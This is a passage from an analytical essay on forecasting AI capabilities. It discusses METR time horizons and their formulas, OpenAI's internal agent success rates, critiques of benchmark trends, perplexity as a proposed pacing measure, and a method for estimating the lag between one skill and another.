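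Experiments that change only the training are more informative. New training raised LongWriter's limit on length, produced excerpts that won over expert writers, and improved a small model's handling of unfamiliar constraints. Training should not have reduced these weaknesses if the architecture fixed them. But the experiments cover only short excerpts, length and simple constraints, so they don't show that more training would teach a model to organise a textbook around what its readers find difficult.

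The timing of progress also favours training as the explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to scores on four measures and tested how well each predicted scores up to six months ahead. On three of the measures, one of the best fits was a pair of straight lines, one for models that write reasoning text and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. These three measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, all of which lean heavily on mathematics or programming.

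Reasoning models did not require a new architecture. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base network as its ordinary chat model. Comparing reasoning models with earlier ones therefore comes close to showing the effect of training alone. The comparison isn't clean, because within the same few months developers expanded reinforcement learning, had models write reasoning text and used more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI also warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

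### Changing the architecture and keeping the data

A full test would train each of two architectures on each of two datasets, giving four models. In an invented example, a transformer scores 40 on some skill after ordinary training and 60 after training aimed at that skill, while a recurrent network scores 42 and 80. Changing only the transformer's training data adds 20 points, and changing only the architecture adds 2. Changing both adds 40, so 18 of those points appear only when the two changes are combined.

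The experiments on tracking swaps come closest to this design:

| Network | Trained on ordinary text | Trained directly on swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No better than guessing | Did not fully learn the task |
| Network with recurrent layers | No better than guessing | Learned it, in one version at about ten times the training length |

The models in the first column had 7 billion weights and those in the second were small, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Comparisons within each column are fair, and they resemble the invented example in that recurrence made a large difference only after training that required it.

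This is the clearest case in which architecture matters, but a short program can do the task instead. Similar results for explanation or design would matter much more. Comparing released models such as Qwen3-Next can't show whether architecture affects those skills, because developers usually change the data, size and architecture together.

Diffusion language models could help test whether writing in one direction hurts long explanations. Most start with a row of blanks and fill in many positions over several rounds, so they can settle the end of a passage before its beginning. Some can also replace words they have already chosen. If one-way writing is the problem, a diffusion model should organise long explanations better than an ordinary model trained on the same text. Diffusion models usually still use a transformer, so an advantage would be evidence that one-way writing causes the problem,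 but not that fixed depth does. The advantage could also come from the training objective, because diffusion models learn to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token.

### Cost and priorities

Architecture can also affect skills indirectly, by increasing the compute that some kinds of training require. In a billion tokens, a model could write 500,000 solutions of 2,000 tokens each, or 10,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. If each piece of work earns one score, the solutions provide 50 times as many rewards, and developers can't tell from a book's single score which chapter was at fault. Each token in a book also takes more compute, because standard attention compares it with about 50,000 earlier tokens on average, versus 1,000 in a solution. A design that handled long texts with less compute might therefore lead to better long explanations by making it practical to train for them.

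Developers' choice of what to reward also matters. Epoch AI found no speed-up on its fourth measure, WeirdML V2, even though a program scores the accuracy of the code a model submits. The tested model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that situation. If so, progress on a task can fail to speed up even when its reward is exact and easy to compute, because few developers trained for it. The evidence is weak because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

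Explanation and design could also improve if someone made them a priority. Cognition had maintainers spend thousands of hours turning their standards into a test because customers pay for code they can merge. Nothing in the transformer prevents a publisher or a school system from paying teachers to do the same for explanations, though it would have to test the rubrics on readers to see whether higher scores meant better understanding.

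## How far can a mathematics score forecast other skills?

Models that score higher in mathematics usually rank higher on other benchmarks too. Forecasting another skill also requires estimating how much it will improve and when, which depends heavily on what developers choose to train. Researchers have proposed measuring overall progress with common scales, such as the length of task a model can complete or how well it predicts text. These scales track general progress well, but they don't predict well when a particular skill will be good enough for ordinary work.

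### How METR turns success rates into hours

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

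log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length in human time, α sets the model's overall level, and β sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right side is zero, so it equals 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is 26 minutes.

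A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. At that time, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

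METR's tasks don't measure mathematics directly, but like many mathematics problems, they have results that a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its few judgement tasks don't yet provide a comparable trend.

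If two skills have the same doubling time, the difference between their horizons gives a lag:

lag = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

A skill with an eighth of the leading skill's horizon is three doublings behind. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a lag of about 11 months. If the weaker skill doubles more slowly, the lag keeps growing.

### Ten times as long is not always much harder

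Equal steps on METR's chart don't always require equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better by all 12 of their measures.

The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are only a little harder for models than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As an invented example, suppose typical difficulty is 5.0 for a 3-minute task, 5.5 for a 30-minute task and 8.8 for a five-hour task. A model would need to gain 0.5 points for the first increase and 3.3 points for the second.

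Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). The flat stretch mainly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Extrapolation is the bigger problem, because tasks longer than those in the data could have their own flat or steep stretches.

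The time a task takes people may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for other skills. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. Human time might work poorly for explanation too, since a short explanation for a confused beginner can be harder to give than a long one for an expert.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any particular horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, allowed for errors in the recorded times people took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the recorded times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every recorded time were twice the true one, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling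 time would not change. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which the writer could not check.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. This data from actual work is closer to what a forecaster usually wants to know. The first two rows below show the success rates without human intervention, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows are a rough calculation that fits METR's formula to the middle of each time band.

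| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% result is uncertain because tasks of about 15 minutes are far outside the two bands, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the success rate someone needs.

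The task mix also changed between March and October, so agents may have improved, or researchers may have learned which tasks to give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% success at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. That 54-point difference within one company's technical work is more than twice the seven-month gain in either time band.

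Interviewed researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. Tasks counted as successes can still need human work. In OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The report used an AI agent to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

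According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models do worse on these real tasks than on the easier, more checkable ones in METR's original set, and people disagree about what this means. Part of the difference may come from how each organisation counts hours. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know their projects well. If a newcomer takes three times as long as an experienced employee, a 27-hour task on METR's scale would take the employee nine hours.

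### Do benchmark trends overstate real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark scores greatly overstate the length of tasks that models can complete. He compares time horizons he estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with OpenAI's internal data and similar data from Google. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. Horizons from AI 2027, a forecast of rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predicted.

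Naam's largest ratios use an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, close to the rough estimate in the table. The 26.7-hour estimate is a reconstruction and looks too high, because METR's own November figure was up to 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon. However, METR's new tasks are harder, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

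The ratio also depends on the success rate. At 50%, METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data. This gap is much smaller than any of Naam's, though the figures cover different models.

Naam lists three objections to his argument, including that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Converting the index to hours adds another source of error, which could change the size of the gap considerably but wouldn't affect the low success rates on OpenAI's tasks.

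Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data to test this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the share is not a success rate and can't go on the same scale.

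The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for an improvement that no one could make, while METR's tasks have known ways to succeed. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks at every length are impossible, counting only the possible ones raises the October success rates to 51% and 39%, and the implied 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes. This correction is substantial but far too small to explain a 33-fold gap.

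Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do reliably in real work. Epoch AI's tests support this: Hong found that even the top two models on its index missed its standard for employees. The exact ratios are much less certain. Slow growth at 80% success also doesn't rule out fast growth at 50%, which is often more useful when someone can easily check the result and try again.

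### Could one number replace the benchmarks?

OpenAI has suggested a measure that doesn't depend on a set of tasks. On 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested yardstick, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. Its formula is closely related to the pretraining objective:

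perplexity = e^(−average of log P)

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 50%, 25% and 25%, its perplexity is about 2.8. That is the same as if it had been choosing each time among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Researchers can use perplexity to compare many generations of models on the same text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) records how well its base models predict the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

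Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Good evidence supports Kaplan's first objection. DeepSeek's R1 and its ordinary chat model share a base network, so a measure of that network would give them the same score, even though R1 could reason through far longer problems. A company could also still improve its models with reinforcement learning under a limit on base-model perplexity.

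An average over all tokens can also hide a large gain in one skill. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text depend on one skill, and a new model raises each one's probability from 1% to 50% while predicting everything else as before. The average loss falls by 0.039, so perplexity falls by less than 4%. Perplexity can't show whether explanation is catching up with mathematics, though it may be a useful sign of general progress in pretraining.

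### From mathematics to AI research

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

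The inference has two steps, from mathematics to AI research and from AI research to everything else. The first is plausible because programs can check much of AI research, for example by measuring whether a change lowers a model's loss or makes its code faster. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

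METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

However, failures usually do less harm in mathematics than in AI research. *On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay, points out that a model's best performance matters most when one success is enough and results are easy to check. OpenAI fully solved only about 6% of the open problems it posed in October, but that still produced hundreds of theorems. In AI research, a failed training experiment can occupy expensive processors for weeks, and a misleading result can misdirect later work.

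The inference from better AI research to gains in every other field is weaker. Better AI researchers could find ways to train skills that are hard to check, but they would still need good evidence of what helps a reader or a client. In some fields that evidence takes a long time to gather, however capable the researcher is.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts are about different events, because AI could match the best experts in every field and still lack some less impressive skill that full automation requires.

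### How one weak skill limits a whole job

*On Jaggedness* uses a simple model in which a job's output is the product of the skill levels it needs. Suppose a job needs ten skills, each rated from 0 to 1, and a language model has nine at 0.95 and one at 0.3.

| Change | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95⁹ × 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Raise the nine strong skills to 0.99 | 0.99⁹ × 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Raise the weak skill to 0.6 | 0.95⁹ × 0.6 | 0.38 |

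Doubling the weak skill helps more than bringing the other nine close to perfection. If mathematics is one of the nine, raising it alone from 0.95 to 0.99 increases output only from 0.189 to 0.197. Even if all nine were at 1, output could not exceed 0.3.

This can make progress at work look slow and then suddenly fast. Benchmark averages rise as developers improve the strong skills, but the job barely changes. When they improve the weak skill, output can double even though the average of the ten levels rises by only 0.03.

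People can also do the weak part themselves. If a person does it at a level of 0.9, output rises to 0.57 even if the model doesn't improve. This works when the job divides neatly, as when a person chooses the design and a model writes the code. It is harder when good and bad work are mixed, as in an explanation with a few misleading sentences.

Multiplication is a strong assumption, because in some jobs a strong skill can make up for a weak one, and workers can skip or simplify a difficult step. The example still shows why a forecast should start from the skills a job needs and how much each one limits the result, rather than from an average score.

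### A procedure for forecasting one skill from another

A forecast with a range is much easier to judge than a single number. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But METR's 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of up to 27 hours is well within Cotra's original range, although it comes from a new set of tasks.

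The same approach can work for two skills, such as mathematics and software design:

1. Collect scores for both skills from the same series of models, with the same grading throughout. For explanation or design, this will usually require blind human judges. Leave out tests on which most models score near 0% or 100%.
2. Choose comparable milestones, such as horizons of one, two and four hours at the same success rate. For each one, record how many months after mathematics the other skill reached it.
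3. Average these lags and calculate a range for the next one.
4. Make forecasts for newer models that played no part in the calculation, and record the errors. Compare them with a simpler forecast that extends the other skill's own trend. If the mathematics score doesn't reduce the errors, leave it out.
5. Start a new estimate when developers change what they train for, because the old lag may no longer apply.

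If the lags vary randomly around a steady average and roughly follow a bell curve, the range in the third step is

average lag ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of past lags, s is their standard deviation, and k depends on n and on how wide a range the forecaster wants. For an 80% range, k is 1.89 with three lags and 1.38 with ten.

In an invented example, design reached the three milestones 11, 8 and 14 months after mathematics. The average is 11 months and the standard deviation is 3, so the 80% range is about 4.5 to 17.5 months. If mathematics reaches an eight-hour horizon at the start of January 2027, the best guess is that design will reach it at the start of December 2027, with a range from mid-May 2027 to mid-June 2028.

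The order of the lags also matters. If they had been 8, 11 and 14 months, in that order, design would be falling further behind each time, and a forecaster should expect a lag of about 17 months instead of 11. Three lags are too few to confidently distinguish such a trend from chance. The lag of 10 to 16 months between contest success and famous research results is even weaker evidence, because it comes from a single sequence of events within mathematics.
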